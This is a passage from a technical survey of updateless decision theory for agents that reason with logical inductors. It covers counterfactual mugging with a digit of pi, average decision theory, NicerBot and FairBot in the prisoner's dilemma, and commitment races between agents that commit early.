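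Demski and Garrabrant make the same point with a card game that they call equivalent to counterfactual mugging. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob's payoffs reward him for stating his true belief, and he is good at predicting how Alice plays. If Alice shows a low card, p is 0 and she loses nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob knows that a hidden card is high, so she loses $1 whenever she draws a high card, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob always says 50%, and she loses 25 cents every time. With a low card in her hand, she can save 25 cents by showing it, just as an agent that knows the digit is even can save $100 by refusing.

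In each of these cases, the agent would have committed in advance if it could. Garrabrant considered this the more important lesson, because an agent that expects to take the $10 whatever the bit is would want to replace its own decision theory.

Policy selection handles the hidden bit easily. The agent learns b_n at step n, so the market is still at 50% at any earlier commitment time, and the predictor is strong enough to work out which policy the agent chose. With digits of pi, how soon the market can predict a digit depends on how hard that digit is to compute, so f(n) < n does not guarantee that the market is still at 50% when the agent commits.

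### Averaging over many digits

Two earlier designs for agents with logical inductors make opposite choices when the coin is logical. Asymptotic decision theory, which gets the million from a weak predictor, refuses to pay Omega. It evaluates each strategy by the inductor's best current estimate of what the strategy would earn in the problem at hand. If the digit is already known to be even, that estimate is −$100 for paying and $0 for refusing.

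About half a year before he proposed policy selection, Demski described an alternative called average decision theory in *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions*. The agent has a finite list of strategies and a tolerance ε. At problem n, it calculates the average utility that each strategy would have earned over problems 1 to n − 1. It keeps its current strategy unless another one's average is higher by more than ε.

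For example, let problem n use the nth decimal digit of pi, and let the agent start out refusing. The first digit is 1, so an agent that would have paid gets $10,000. The average is now $10,000 for paying and $0 for refusing, so the agent switches to paying. The second digit is 4, so Omega asks for $100, and the agent pays even if it has already computed that digit. Seven of the first ten digits (1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6, 5, 3, 5) are odd, so the average for paying after ten problems is $6,970. If half of pi's digits are odd in the long run, which nobody has proved, the average tends to $4,950.

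Demski proved a theorem about this design under a condition he called tail-dependence. A sequence of problems is tail-dependent if, whenever two strategies agree from some problem onwards and the average utility of one tends to a limit, the average utility of the other tends to the same limit. Early mistakes may affect later problems, as long as the effect eventually fades. If the sequence is tail-dependent and every strategy on the list has a limiting average, the agent's average also tends to a limit, which is at most ε below that of the best strategy on the list.

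Since each strategy's average tends to a limit, all the averages eventually stay almost constant. Each switch takes the agent to a strategy whose average is more than ε higher, so it can switch only a few more times. After its last switch, the agent agrees with one strategy forever, so by tail-dependence the agent's limiting average equals that strategy's. If some other strategy's limit were more than ε higher, the agent would have switched again.

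The proof assumes that the agent can work out what it would have earned by following a different strategy, which nobody knows how to do in general. If the averages take too long to compute, the agent can use a logical inductor's expectation of each one instead, because those expectations tend to the same limits. The guarantee fails when one early decision has permanent consequences, which the agent ignores when it chooses.

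A commenter attributed the difference between the two designs to convergence. An agent that always pays takes the same action every time, but its expected utility jumps between $10,000 and −$100 once the market knows each digit. Asymptotic decision theory needs expected utilities that converge, and averaging makes them converge. The commenter described averaging as adding artificial uncertainty about the digit. Demski compared it to pretending not to know which problem in the sequence one is facing. He said this differs from using the beliefs an inductor had before it learned some fact, because average decision theory uses the inductor's latest beliefs.

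Whether the agent pays therefore depends on which sequence the problem belongs to. If the sequence contained only the positions at which the digit of pi is even, paying would average −$100 and refusing $0, so the agent would refuse. More generally, the agent pays if the share of odd digits in the sequence exceeds 1 in 101 by enough to overcome ε. An agent that Omega asks to pay when the digit is 4 is in the same situation in either sequence, but it decides differently.

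The choice of sequence matters in the original problem too. A commenter on Nesov's post pointed out that Omega could look up the digit first and play only when it would collect. Nesov answered that Omega decides whether to play without regard to the digit. The sequence of even digits corresponds to an Omega that breaks this rule, and refusing such an Omega is correct. But an agent that Omega approaches only once can't observe whether Omega follows the rule.

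Demski thought that the sequence plays much the same role as the prior in updateless decision theory, because it determines which possibilities the agent prepares for. As a rule of thumb, he suggested choosing the broader sequence unless there was a reason not to, but he did not expect to find a good notion of a universal sequence. He thought one could guarantee good results for several sequences at once only if none was a subsequence of another, and the even digits are a subsequence of all the digits.

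The early market in policy selection makes a single estimate for a whole range of problems, although the agent does not have to name a sequence. If the market spread its probability evenly over that range, its estimate for paying would be about $4,950, even if anyone who knew n could easily compute each digit. The agent would pay in cases that Demski's condition excludes, for the same reason that average decision theory pays. If Omega played only on even digits, the early market would learn from exploration that paying always costs $100, and the agent would refuse.

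## Whether a logical coin can be treated as undecided

An agent that commits to paying Omega acts on a 50% probability that it knows is wrong by the time it pays. When the coin is a mathematical fact, such as the value of a digit, researchers disagree about whether this is reasonable and whether "what the agent would have done if the digit were different" means anything.

### Who gets the money

Demski's *Two Types of Updatelessness* (February 2018) separates two kinds of updateless reasoning. In an all-upside case, the agent that makes the decision is better off. Agent Simulates Predictor is an example, because an agent that keeps to its commitment gets the million. In a mixed-upside case, the gain goes to another possible version of the agent, one the deciding agent no longer believes in. Counterfactual mugging is mixed-upside, because the agent that hands over $100 already knows the digit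 is even.

In mixed-upside cases, the best policy also depends on the agent's probabilities. In Agent Simulates Predictor, committing earns more whatever probabilities the market assigns to claims about pi. In counterfactual mugging, paying is a good policy at some early prices and a bad one at others. Everyone can agree on 50% for an ordinary coin, but the price of a logical coin depends on how long the market has run, and Demski found it unclear which price should count as the real prior. He regarded choices that are good at every price as much more objectively good.

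A commenter objected that the gain goes to a different possible self in both cases. Suppose an agent in Agent Simulates Predictor looks up the forecast and finds that the opaque box is empty. If it takes only that box, it gets nothing, and the million goes to a version that finds the box full. The commenter thought the cases differ because a policy of taking only the opaque box makes an empty box impossible, while the agent that Omega asks for $100 exists whatever its policy. Demski agreed and added that every commitment rules out some possible worlds, and that doing so is a definite improvement in all-upside cases and an uncertain gamble in mixed-upside ones.

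Asymptotic decision theory succeeds only in all-upside cases. Demski thought it unlikely that any natural design would succeed only in mixed-upside ones. Policy selection handles both to some extent, but he suspected two mechanisms might do better, one with strong guarantees for the all-upside cases and one with weaker guarantees for the rest. He later said he still used the distinction, but it had not yet led to a solution of either part.

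Another commenter saw no point in weaker guarantees, because an AI that expected to meet Omega would not keep a theory that refuses to pay. Demski replied that this kind of consistency may be incompatible with logical uncertainty. The agent has to be ignorant enough to pay Omega, but not so ignorant that it misunderstands the problem and does something random. He saw no natural dividing line between these levels of ignorance. For example, if the coin depends on whether a large number is prime, each further test can reverse the agent's choice.

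A third commenter thought that policy selection needed no such compromise because it follows from a theorem of Leonard Savage. Under this theorem, anyone whose preferences among acts meet certain conditions behaves as if maximising expected utility. An act can be any function from things the agent doesn't control to outcomes, so a policy counts as an act. Demski replied that the theorem doesn't determine how long to think before choosing the policy.

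A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* argued that a logical coin should be treated like any other. Suppose a safe hides some ordinary fact, and its combination is the answer to a mathematical problem. Someone who can't solve the problem knows neither the fact nor the answer, and the two kinds of ignorance feel exactly the same. Another commenter replied that they play different roles in updateless decision theory. The theory assumes a fixed collection of possible worlds, and an agent learns from an observation only where in the collection it is. A calculation can show that some of those worlds were never possible, which changes the value of every policy. The commenter did not know how an agent should balance its valuations from before and after the calculation, but tentatively concluded that it should not pay.

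### A coin that might turn out to be easy

In the comments on *Two Types of Updatelessness*, the commenter who had insisted on consistency tried to solve the problem with an agent that searches for proofs. Let C be the statement "the digit is even". The agent looks only at short proofs. The predictor looks at medium proofs, which are long enough to simulate the agent in full, and this fact has a short proof. Proving or disproving C takes a long proof. The payoffs are as follows.

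- If C is true and the agent pays, it loses $100.
- If C is false and there is a medium proof of "if C, then the agent pays", the agent gets $10,000.
- Otherwise it gets nothing.

The agent goes through all short proofs of statements of the form "if the agent does X, it gets Y if C is true and Z if C is false". It then takes the action with the highest Y + Z, which amounts to treating C as a fair coin.

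There is a short proof that paying gives −$100 on one outcome of the coin and $10,000 on the other, for a total of $9,900. The agent would refuse only if it found a short proof that refusing gives $0 and $10,000. That requires a medium proof of "if C, then the agent pays". But if the agent refuses, there is also a medium proof that it refuses, because a medium proof is long enough to include a simulation of the agent. Together, these give a medium proof that C is false, which contradicts the assumption that settling C takes a long proof. So the agent pays.

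The commenter then pointed out a flaw in this result. Only the person who set up the problem knows that the coin is hard. As far as the agent can tell, C might have a medium disproof. If it does, "if C, then the agent pays" has a medium proof even if the agent refuses, because a false statement implies everything. The predictor would then reward refusers too, so refusing would yield $10,000 and paying only $9,900. To rule this out, the agent would have to prove that C has no medium disproof. That is at least as hard as proving that the agent's axioms lead to no contradiction within medium length, which an agent limited to short proofs can't do. So the agent pays only because it can't work out what would happen if it refused.

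The commenter considered this the main problem with logical coins. An agent too weak to compute the coin is also too weak to prove that the coin is hard to compute, so it can't rule out that it will soon find the answer. The commenter expected the same difficulty with logical inductors.

Demski disagreed, because an inductor can guess that a coin is hard without proving it. It can base the guess on experience with similar coins, or on cryptographic assumptions, which are the unproved beliefs that certain computations are hard and that encryption relies on. If the inductor has no grounds for such a guess, it should give some probability to the coin being easy.

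If the agent uses probabilities, a small chance that the coin is easy does little harm. Suppose the price of C is 50%, and let r be the probability that the predictor finds a disproof if C is false. Refusing is worth 0.5 × r × $10,000, or $5,000 × r, and paying is worth $4,950, so refusing is better only if r is above 99%. If r is that high, the agent would be right to refuse, because nearly every agent would get the reward. The market can also learn r. The deductive process can eventually work out whether the predictor found a disproof in an earlier problem, so traders who estimate this accurately make money. The estimate is reliable only if later coins are about as hard as earlier ones.

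The commenter conceded that Demski might be right and that an inductor might quickly become confident that the coin is hard. Updatelessness would then seem easy to program with what is essentially policy selection, in which the agent quickly chooses a successor program and runs it. The successor would pay in counterfactual mugging, and it would compute a digit of pi before betting on it. The commenter still had the reservation that applies to "son-of-X" theories, and thought that working out the successor's shape might be the whole task of decision theory.

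### A prior that already contains the digits

A logical inductor's early market state is a poor substitute for a prior, because conditioning it on theorems doesn't produce the later market state. Universal inductors seemed to offer something closer to a real prior. A universal inductor is a logical inductor whose deductive process releases nothing, and whose prices at every step form a probability distribution over infinite strings of 0s and 1s. To reason about arithmetic, one matches each place in the string with a statement and conditions on the theorems of Peano arithmetic. Conditioning on the theorems of set theory instead gives an inductor for set theory.

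An updateless agent could then have two parts. One proves theorems, and the other uses the distribution, before any conditioning, to choose a policy that assigns an action to each set of theorems the first might prove. This follows Dai's theory, with theorems in place of observations.

The design fails in counterfactual mugging because a universal inductor is uncertain about which axioms hold, not about what a computation will output. For example, a short program prints the binary digits of pi, so the distribution gives that exact infinite string positive probability in the limit. A string that matches pi for a long time and then differs usually takes a longer program, so it gets less probability.

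Suppose the limiting distribution gives the string for pi a probability of one in a million, and gives a combined probability of one in a billion to all the strings that match pi for the first 1,000 digits but differ later. After observing 1,000 digits of pi, the inductor assigns a probability of about 99.9% to all the remaining digits matching too. As the number of matching digits grows, the combined probability of the strings that differ later shrinks to zero, so the inductor's probability for pi tends to 100%, even without any information about arithmetic.

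At any given step, no inductor can predict a digit that is too hard to compute, but the argument concerns the limit, which no program can calculate exactly. An agent that stops a universal inductor early can still be undecided about a distant digit, but it then has to choose when to stop, just as it does with an ordinary logical inductor.

An agent that uses the limiting distribution is almost certain of the digit, so it does not treat the coin as a gamble. It refuses to pay if the digit is even. If the digit is odd, it adopts a policy of paying when asked, since it is almost certain that Omega will never ask. This looks like the best possible result if the agent collects the reward, because it never pays for the sake of an impossible world. It collects only if Omega leaves the agent's knowledge of the digit intact when working out what would happen if the digit were even.

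### What else would change if the digit did

Suppose the digit is odd, and Omega wants to know whether the agent would pay if the digit were even. If the agent's program computes the digit in only one place, Omega can change the result there. An inductor has no such place, because its traders compute digits of pi in many ways. Some use a well-known algorithm, and others use algorithms that nobody has invented yet. Some estimate digits by random sampling or calculate in encrypted form. Others check their own work and report an error if anyone has changed a bit. Traders can also bid on an obscure statement so that its price encodes digits of pi, which other traders read.

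To convince the whole market that the digit is even, Omega would have to falsify all of these calculations, then everything connected to them, until it had changed all of mathematics. Critics of logical updatelessness conclude that there is no clean way to suppose that one digit differs and everything else stays the same. Some mathematical counterfactuals make no sense at all. For example, if an agent's program relies on a factoring method that works for every matrix, there is no answer to what the program would do if no such method existed.

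Omega could still change only the calculations that it recognises, but then the reward depends on how the agent computes. Suppose two agents both know that the digit is odd. In the first agent's market, most of the money belongs to traders whose calculations Omega doesn't recognise, so the market still prices "the digit is odd" near 1 after Omega's changes. The agent infers that it is inside Omega's hypothetical, where paying loses no real money, so it pays. In the second agent's market, the wealthy traders use the well-known algorithm, so after the changes the agent believes that the digit is even and refuses to pay. Omega gives the first agent $10,000 and the second nothing, although they have the same knowledge and would act alike in every real situation.

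On this view, the problem is unfair because Omega rewards how an agent thinks instead of what it does. Omega tampers with the agent's beliefs by changing the traders' results. People have little control over what they would do if someone had convinced them that the Moon was about to hit the Earth, and the agent has no more control over its altered copy. An agent that cares about the reward is then trying to influence a computation that Omega runs, which doesn't require it to care about impossible worlds.

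An agent that knows how Omega makes its changes could rewrite itself to pay exactly when its beliefs show signs of those changes. This works only if Omega simulates the rewritten agent. Omega might instead reason that, if the digit were even, the agent would have noticed earlier and rewritten itself to refuse.

The two-agent example is less of a problem for policy selection. If Omega changes only the late market, an agent committed to paying whenever Omega asks still pays, so it doesn't matter which traders Omega recognises. The problem remains if the policy depends on the digit's late price.

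One attempt to define the what-if without editing anyone's calculations, suggested in the comments on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, is to compare the lengths of proofs. If the digit is odd, "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent refuses" both have proofs, because their condition is false. But if the first has a much shorter proof, Omega should expect the agent to pay. Two different actions can't both have very short proofs of this kind, since together they would give a short proof that the digit is not even.

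A commenter objected that some digits might have very short proofs, and that an agent should not lose its reward because of this. The reply was that a logical coin may have to be harder to prove than simple statements about the agent. If the coin were as simple as "1 ≠ 1", even an agent that considers only causal effects would have known the answer beforehand and not promised to pay.

By this standard, early commitment helps. Once an agent has committed at step f(n) to paying whenever Omega asks, proving that it pays requires working through the market's computation only up to that step. For the one-stage agent, the proof must continue to step n, by which time the market has priced the digit.

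*Counterfactuals, thick and thin* describes a more general reason why an inductor's probabilities don't settle such questions. Suppose you guess heads and a coin lands tails. If you had guessed tails, the coin would presumably still have landed tails. But if you hold fixed that your guess and the coin differ, instead of how the coin landed, then it would have landed heads. Both answers fit the same probabilities for guesses and coins. A thin counterfactual is any rule for what would have happened that fits the probabilities. A thick one also includes a reason to prefer that rule, such as a model of what causes what. According to the post, nobody had yet formalised a thick concept for logical uncertainty.

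### A forecast made before anyone knows the digit

Omega can avoid these difficulties if it is itself uncertain about the digit when it makes its forecast. For example, suppose that nobody can learn anything about the parity of the 10^10th digit of pi with 10^5 steps of computation, but that anyone can compute the digit with 10^100 steps.

1. At the first time, everyone has 10^5 steps. Omega sets p equal to its conditional probability that the agent will pay $1 later, given that the digit is odd.
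2. At the second time, everyone has 10^100 steps and can work out the digit.
3. If the digit is even, Omega tosses a coin that lands heads with probability p, and gives the agent $10 on heads.
4. If the digit is odd, the agent may pay Omega $1.

An agent that always pays gets p close to 1, so before anyone knows the digit, its expected gain is 0.5 × $10 − 0.5 × $1 = $4.50. An agent that always refuses gets p close to 0 and gains nothing. The one-stage agent refuses, because once it knows that the digit is odd, paying costs it a dollar and gains it nothing.

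Nobody in this example has to imagine a false digit, because Omega's p is an ordinary conditional probability. Its condition, "the digit is odd", has a probability of about 50%, so Omega isn't dividing one tiny number by another. If Omega is a logical inductor that faces many such problems, its traders can see how the agent acted in the cases where the digit was odd, which will be about half of them. Garrabrant's hidden-bit example used the same kind of forecast, with a random bit instead of a digit.

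The objection from impossible what-ifs therefore applies only if Omega already knows the digit when it makes its forecast. If Omega doesn't yet know the digit, the problem is fair. It is still mixed-upside, because an agent that pays has already learned that the digit is odd. Policy selection gets the $4.50 if the agent commits early enough for Omega to predict its policy, as in Agent Simulates Predictor.

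### Whose ignorance counts

In that example, the agent and Omega are equally ignorant at the start. In the discussion of *Two Types of Updatelessness*, a commenter considered a case where they are not. Omega says that it would have given the agent $100 if the second prime number were 4, but only if the agent would otherwise have given it $1. (The second prime is 3.) The commenter thought that the agent should not return to an artificial state of not knowing the second prime. Instead, it should ask how Omega came to choose this fact, using its real uncertainty about Omega's starting conditions. The commenter was confused about how this would work, because the agent would have to ignore that Omega had asked this particular question, and it was unclear how far back in Omega's history the agent should go.

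Demski thought that the agent should use its own prior, because a policy is sure to leave the agent with no wish to change its behaviour only if it is best by the agent's own beliefs. If Omega's beliefs counted, the agent would pay $10 for the sake of $1,000,000 in a world that it had always considered incredibly unlikely, just because Omega found that world likely. By the agent's own prior, the deal is worth taking only if that world's probability is above 1 in 100,001. Any market accurate enough at arithmetic to compare policies should put "the second prime is 4" well below that.

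He then had doubts. If Omega simulates a copy of the agent that believes the second prime is 4, the agent would like the copy to pay. But Demski considered this an unfair problem, since no agent can generally do well if Omega edits its mind arbitrarily. He suggested that an agent is inconsistent only if it regrets decisions caused by foreseeable changes in its beliefs during normal operation. Omega may fairly show a copy evidence that the agent expects it might see, but may not give the copy a different prior. An agent might still rewrite itself if it saw such an edit coming, just as it might if Omega threatened everything it valued, but this would not show that its decision theory was flawed.

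Demski also considered whether the agent and its edited copy could make a deal, since each controls whether the other gets money. An agent that cooperates with agents that reason the same way would then act much as the commenter had suggested. But it would still refuse to pay an Omega that it expected to ask for money far more often than it gave any.

The commenter eventually agreed that the agent should probably not pay over the second prime unless Omega did some dramatic editing. On this view, the hard part is understanding an Omega that evaluates mathematical counterfactuals, not designing the agent. But the commenter held that Omega's beliefs matter too. If Omega searches for complicated false statements and offers a reward if they are true, the agent should refuse even if it can't tell whether any of them is true.

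Demski replied that the answer depends on whether the agent is considering one offer or a policy for many. If it knows that it faces only the offer about "P and not P", which is false whatever P is, then Omega will never have to pay. But Omega might have picked the statement by a process that was equally likely to pick a true one or a false one. At the commenter's stakes, a policy of always accepting then earns $100 half of the time and loses $1 the other half, for an average of $49.50. The agent might therefore pay over "P and not P" even though it was never uncertain that the statement is false.

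## Prisoner's dilemma between agents that commit early

The predictors in the earlier problems follow fixed rules, but when the other party also chooses a policy, each one's best policy depends on the other's. Demski gave this case only a few paragraphs when he proposed policy selection, and wrote that he did not know which behaviours were possible. His example was the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The table gives one player's payoff.

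| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Player defects | 3 | 1 |

If the player cooperates with probability x and the other independently cooperates with probability y, the player's average payoff is 1 − x + 2y. Lowering x raises this payoff whatever y is. Yet each player gets 2 if both cooperate and only 1 if both defect.

### Why one-stage agents defect

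A one-stage agent defects against an opponent that tries to imitate it because the opponent can't foresee its exploration. The agent takes the $10 for the same reason when its own market is the predictor. Suppose the opponent's market is no stronger than the agent's, and the opponent cooperates with a probability equal to its market's price for "the agent cooperates". If the agent has nearly always cooperated, that price is about 99%, so the agent averages 2.98 when it explores by defecting and 1.98 when it cooperates.

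The agent therefore learns to defect. The inductor's probability that the agent cooperates falls to about 1%, where defecting yields 1.02 and exploratory cooperation yields 0.02. The agent ends up with about half its earlier payoff. If the opponent could foresee exploration, cooperating would yield 2 and defecting 1, and the agent would learn to cooperate.

*Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)* (2018) argues more generally that inductor-based players of similar strength who meet repeatedly settle into a correlated equilibrium of the single game. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a pair of actions from a known distribution and privately tells each player its own action, and neither player can gain by disobeying. A Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's, is the special case where the two actions are drawn independently.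 The only correlated equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection, because a player told to cooperate gains 1 by disobeying.

The proof adapts an older one about players with calibrated forecasts. It assumes that, in the limit, conditioning on a player's own action does not change the probability of the other player's action. A commenter asked whether anyone had proved this assumption for a non-trivial case, such as two perfectly symmetric players.

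The result fails when one player is much stronger. Suppose an agent wants its coin to differ from its opponent's, but gets a small prize if both show heads. The opponent wants the coins to match and can predict everything the agent does except its exploration. In the only Nash equilibrium, both players randomise at close to 50/50. But the weaker agent can hardly ever fool its opponent, so it learns to play heads every time and collect the small prize.

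Exploring single actions predictably does not help. When an agent predictably cooperates, the other player can defect without penalty, so the agent gets 0 and learns to defect.

### NicerBot

Demski introduced NicerBot in *Predictable Exploration* as a policy worth exploring. It estimates the probability that the other player will cooperate and cooperates with slightly higher probability.

Suppose the margin is 5 percentage points. Two NicerBots meet repeatedly, and each estimates that the other will cooperate with the same probability as last time. Both start with an estimate of zero.

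| Problem | Estimate of the other's cooperation | Own probability of cooperating | Average payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 5% | 1.05 |
| 2 | 5% | 10% | 1.10 |
| 10 | 45% | 50% | 1.50 |
| 20 | 95% | 100% | 2.00 |

From the twentieth problem on, both always cooperate. Two players who copied each other without the margin would have stayed at 0%. Mutual cooperation does not depend on the estimates lagging by one problem. If both estimates are accurate, each player's probability must be 5 points above the other's unless it has reached 100%, so both must cooperate with certainty.

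Two NicerBots are not in equilibrium, though. A player who cooperates 95% of the time against a NicerBot still faces certain cooperation and averages 1 − 0.95 + 2 = 2.05, while the NicerBot gets 1.90. If both players learned to undercut, each cooperating 5 points less than its estimate of the other, the run in the table would reverse and reach mutual defection after 20 problems. Demski thought it plausible that play would instead hover around NicerBot, but he offered no proof. He noted that nobody knew the game theory of one-stage agents very well either.

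One-stage agents defect against NicerBot because its choice depends on an estimate that the agent's exploration can't change. They defect against an imitator for the same reason. A NicerBot facing a constant defector cooperates 5% of the time, so its average payoff is 0.95 and the defector's is 1.10. One commenter therefore thought NicerBots were not exploitable in any strong sense.

Demski was prepared to give up on cooperating with one-stage agents, but he also saw a problem with cleverer opponents. A savvy player can defect against NicerBot and hold out for what he called NicerBot++, a policy that cooperates with a much higher probability than the other player does. Suppose NicerBot++ cooperates 40 percentage points more often than the other player. The savvy player cooperates 60% of the time against it and averages 2.40, while NicerBot++ averages 1.20. If the savvy player defects against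 every other policy, none of them earns more than 1. An agent that picks policies by their results will then pick NicerBot++, because 1.20 is the highest payoff it has seen.

Policies can also use statements unrelated to the game. If both players read the same distant digit from the late market, it can act as a shared signal, like a traffic light at a crossing. Demski therefore expected play between policy-selection agents to look more like correlated equilibria than Nash equilibria.

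Other designs reach cooperation without a margin. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) studies programs that can read each other's source code. Its agents cooperate with a range of programs besides exact copies of themselves, and never with a program that defects against them. The simplest such agent, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that the other player will. Suppose two FairBots play each other, and let S be the statement that both cooperate. If S had a proof, each FairBot would find a proof that the other cooperates and so would cooperate, which would make S true. The axioms prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem they also prove S. Both FairBots therefore find a proof and cooperate.

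Oesterheld and colleagues showed that the agents in their theory, which keep testing hypotheses that promise higher rewards, can learn to cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. But their theorem covers every outcome that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself with a single fixed action, which is 1 in this game. These outcomes include mutual cooperation, where each player gets 2, and an unequal split where one gets 2.40 and the other 1.20.

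### When one player commits earlier

Demski expected the situation to change dramatically if the players had different commitment times, but he did not work out how. The game of Chicken illustrates one effect of different commitment times. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. If both swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, the one who goes straight gets 1 and the other gets −1. If neither swerves, both get −10.

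Suppose A and B use the same inductor, but A commits at step 100 and B at step 1,000. When A's exploration draws the policy "always go straight", B's market correctly predicts this by step 1,000, so B treats A's policy as fixed. B gets −1 if it swerves and −10 if it goes straight, so it swerves. A's early market learns that "always go straight" is worth 1, and A adopts it. B has better beliefs than A but does worse, like the agent in Newcomb's problem that commits only after the forecast.

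If neither player commits first, who yields can depend on chance. *Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)* sketches a game of Chicken between two one-stage agents. In A's market, a wealthy trader pushes down the estimated value of swerving on even-numbered days, and in B's market another does the same on odd-numbered days. Each agent learns to swerve on the days when the other goes straight. The pattern probably continues after the traders run out of money, because an agent that explores going straight on a day when it usually swerves will crash, which confirms its belief that it should swerve.

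In the prisoner's dilemma, an unconditional commitment is useless, because if A commits to cooperating, B still defects. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that conditional commitments, where each player commits to cooperating if the other makes the same commitment, can make mutual cooperation stable.

The player who commits first can also use a conditional commitment to take more than half. A can commit to "cooperate 60% of the time if the late price of B's cooperation is near 100%, and otherwise defect". B, committing later, can get 1.20 by always cooperating and at most 1 otherwise, so it cooperates and A averages 2.40. The earlier player only has to be predictable, whereas a savvy player needed many rounds to train its opponent to accept this split.

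### The race to decide first

In 2019 Demski argued that this advantage undermines updateless reasoning whenever both players use it. An updateless agent wants to commit before the other player, so that the other has to adapt, and to predict how the other will adapt. It can do both against an agent that responds to what it learns, so it can bully that agent in Chicken or refuse to be bullied. Two updateless agents each try to decide before the other, so they race to make the least informed decision.

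The race makes the choice harder and leaves less time to make it. A player who picks an action in the prisoner's dilemma has two options. A player who picks a response to each of the other's two actions has four. To respond to the other player's choice among those four, it picks from 2^4 = 16 policies, and one level further up there are 2^16 = 65,536. A player might, for example, make each choice at a step equal to the base-2 logarithm, rounded down, of the step at which it would make the choice one level below.

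| What the player picks | Options | Step at which it decides |
|---|---|---|
| An action | 2 | 1,000,000 |
| A response to the other's action | 4 | 19 |
| A response to the other's response | 16 | 4 |
| A response one level higher | 65,536 | 2 |

Policy selection stops at a fixed level, but this does not remove the coordination problem. Two players who each pick a policy at step 19 face the same problem as two who each pick an action at step 1,000,000, except that the players at step 19 have more options and worse beliefs.

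Demski's second argument was about equilibrium selection, or how players come to expect the same equilibrium when a game has several. Most accounts he knew of rely on players learning what to expect of each other by playing many times, or imagining that they do. An agent that has committed early has given up that experience. Demski compared two such agents to people who try to coordinate by writing down their decisions without looking at each other's. Each agent can coordinate with its own possible selves because they share a prior, but two different agents may not start from the same prior, and neither can find out whether they do without learning something first.

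He thought that even proof-based agents learn in a sense. One can compute their actions in stages, treating a statement as provable at a given stage if it held at every earlier one. FairBot then cooperates at the first stage, because there are no earlier stages, and continues until the other player defects, after which it always defects. In repeated games, this strategy is called grim trigger.

Repetition makes cooperation possible for agents that learn, but it also allows many other equilibria, some of them very bad. Demski said that researchers had found it hard to design agents that avoid the bad ones. He described his case as intuitions that fell far short of a proof. He still thought it wise to be updateless about ordinary observations. For logical information, he suggested an agent that learns to be updateless instead of relying on a fixed prior.

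### Whether the fault lies in game theory

A commenter replied that multiplayer games have no best player, because which player does best depends on who else is playing. On this view, updateless decision theory solves part of the problem and nobody can solve all of it. Another commenter stated this as a simple theorem for games with several Nash equilibria. If opponents aim for different equilibria, the best strategy depends on which opponent one meets. In Chicken, the right reply to a driver who always goes straight is to swerve, but a driver known to reply this way gives other drivers a reason to go straight.

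Demski accepted that no strategy works against every opponent, but he did not accept this as a defense of the theory. A single agent in an unknown environment also has no strategy that is best in every case, but decision theory can still identify the best one given the agent's uncertainty. Nash equilibrium provides no comparable guidance, because it assumes that the players already know which equilibrium they are in. He wanted a theory that treats other agents as part of the environment, without special rules for them.

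The first commenter answered that game theory needs no such rules, because it doesn't depend on how players reason. It describes the three mating strategies of the side-blotched lizard, which presumably involve no reasoning. When players reason, none of them can escape a bad situation alone, so the commenter saw game theory as a limit on what any decision theory can achieve.

### Commitment races

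*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes the same danger for the broader class of agents that choose only by the expected consequences of their actions. Such agents will threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and give in to credible threats themselves, so each gains by committing before the others. An agent is late if it already knows about the other's commitment when it makes its own choice, regardless of clock time.

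His example is two AIs that resolve early to punish anyone who bullies them, but have slightly different ideas of what counts as bullying. Suppose they have to divide 100 units of some resource, and B has no use for more than 50. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the two gains, which gives 50 units to each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each AI the same fraction of the most it could get, so A gets 67 units and B gets 33. If A has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, they claim 117 units between them, and each regards the other's claim as bullying.

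Kokotajlo considered the objection that intelligent agents would foresee this and choose better commitments. He replied that they would weigh the value of further thought against the value of committing early, and that the value of committing early would push them to commit sooner than is good for them collectively. Another objection was that threats and costly fights are fairly rare in human society. He answered that an AI can bind itself far more firmly than a person can, by altering its own code. He was not certain that the problem was big.

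In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), which draws on his work with Demski on logical updatelessness, Martín Soto described a trade-off between learning, which lets an agent respond well to what others do, and committing, which stops others from exploiting its responses. In the game of Chicken above, going straight has the higher expected payoff when the other driver's chance of swerving is above 90%. Two agents that each put this chance at 95% expect to gain 0.45 by committing to go straight. Both commit and get −10, even though each maximised expected utility by its own prior. Soto thought it unlikely that most superintelligent AIs would settle on the same degree of updatelessness or coordinate easily without such races.

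Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *Functional Decision Theory*, objected that updateless agents have no reason to avoid information, since they can learn whatever they like and respond as their earlier selves would have wanted. Soto agreed, and said that his argument concerned which information an agent's actions should depend on. An agent must settle that before it knows much about the other players, and different priors lead to different answers. He also questioned the expectation that smarter agents coordinate better. A Go player who improves will find it easier to beat a human but no easier to beat a copy of itself. Smarter agents may likewise get better at both cooperating and cheating.

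Another commenter proposed that agents should be updateless about observations but update on the results of their own computations. Such an agent never has a reason to stop thinking, so the race to commit early doesn't start. It refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging with a logical coin, a loss the commenter was willing to accept. Soto doubted that one can sharply separate observations from computations, and that other agents would give up the advantage of committing early. The commenter asked for a realistic bargaining situation in which logical updatelessness helps, because the discussion seemed to show that it leads to terrible decisions.

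Others have proposed ways to make a race to commit less damaging. One proposal imposes a delay before any commitment becomes binding, after which each agent can confirm or withdraw its own depending on what the others decide. A second has each agent choose a way of deciding that rewards the other most for openly playing its part in an outcome the agent considers fair. A critic objected that the second proposal requires thinking about what the other agent will do, which a race discourages.

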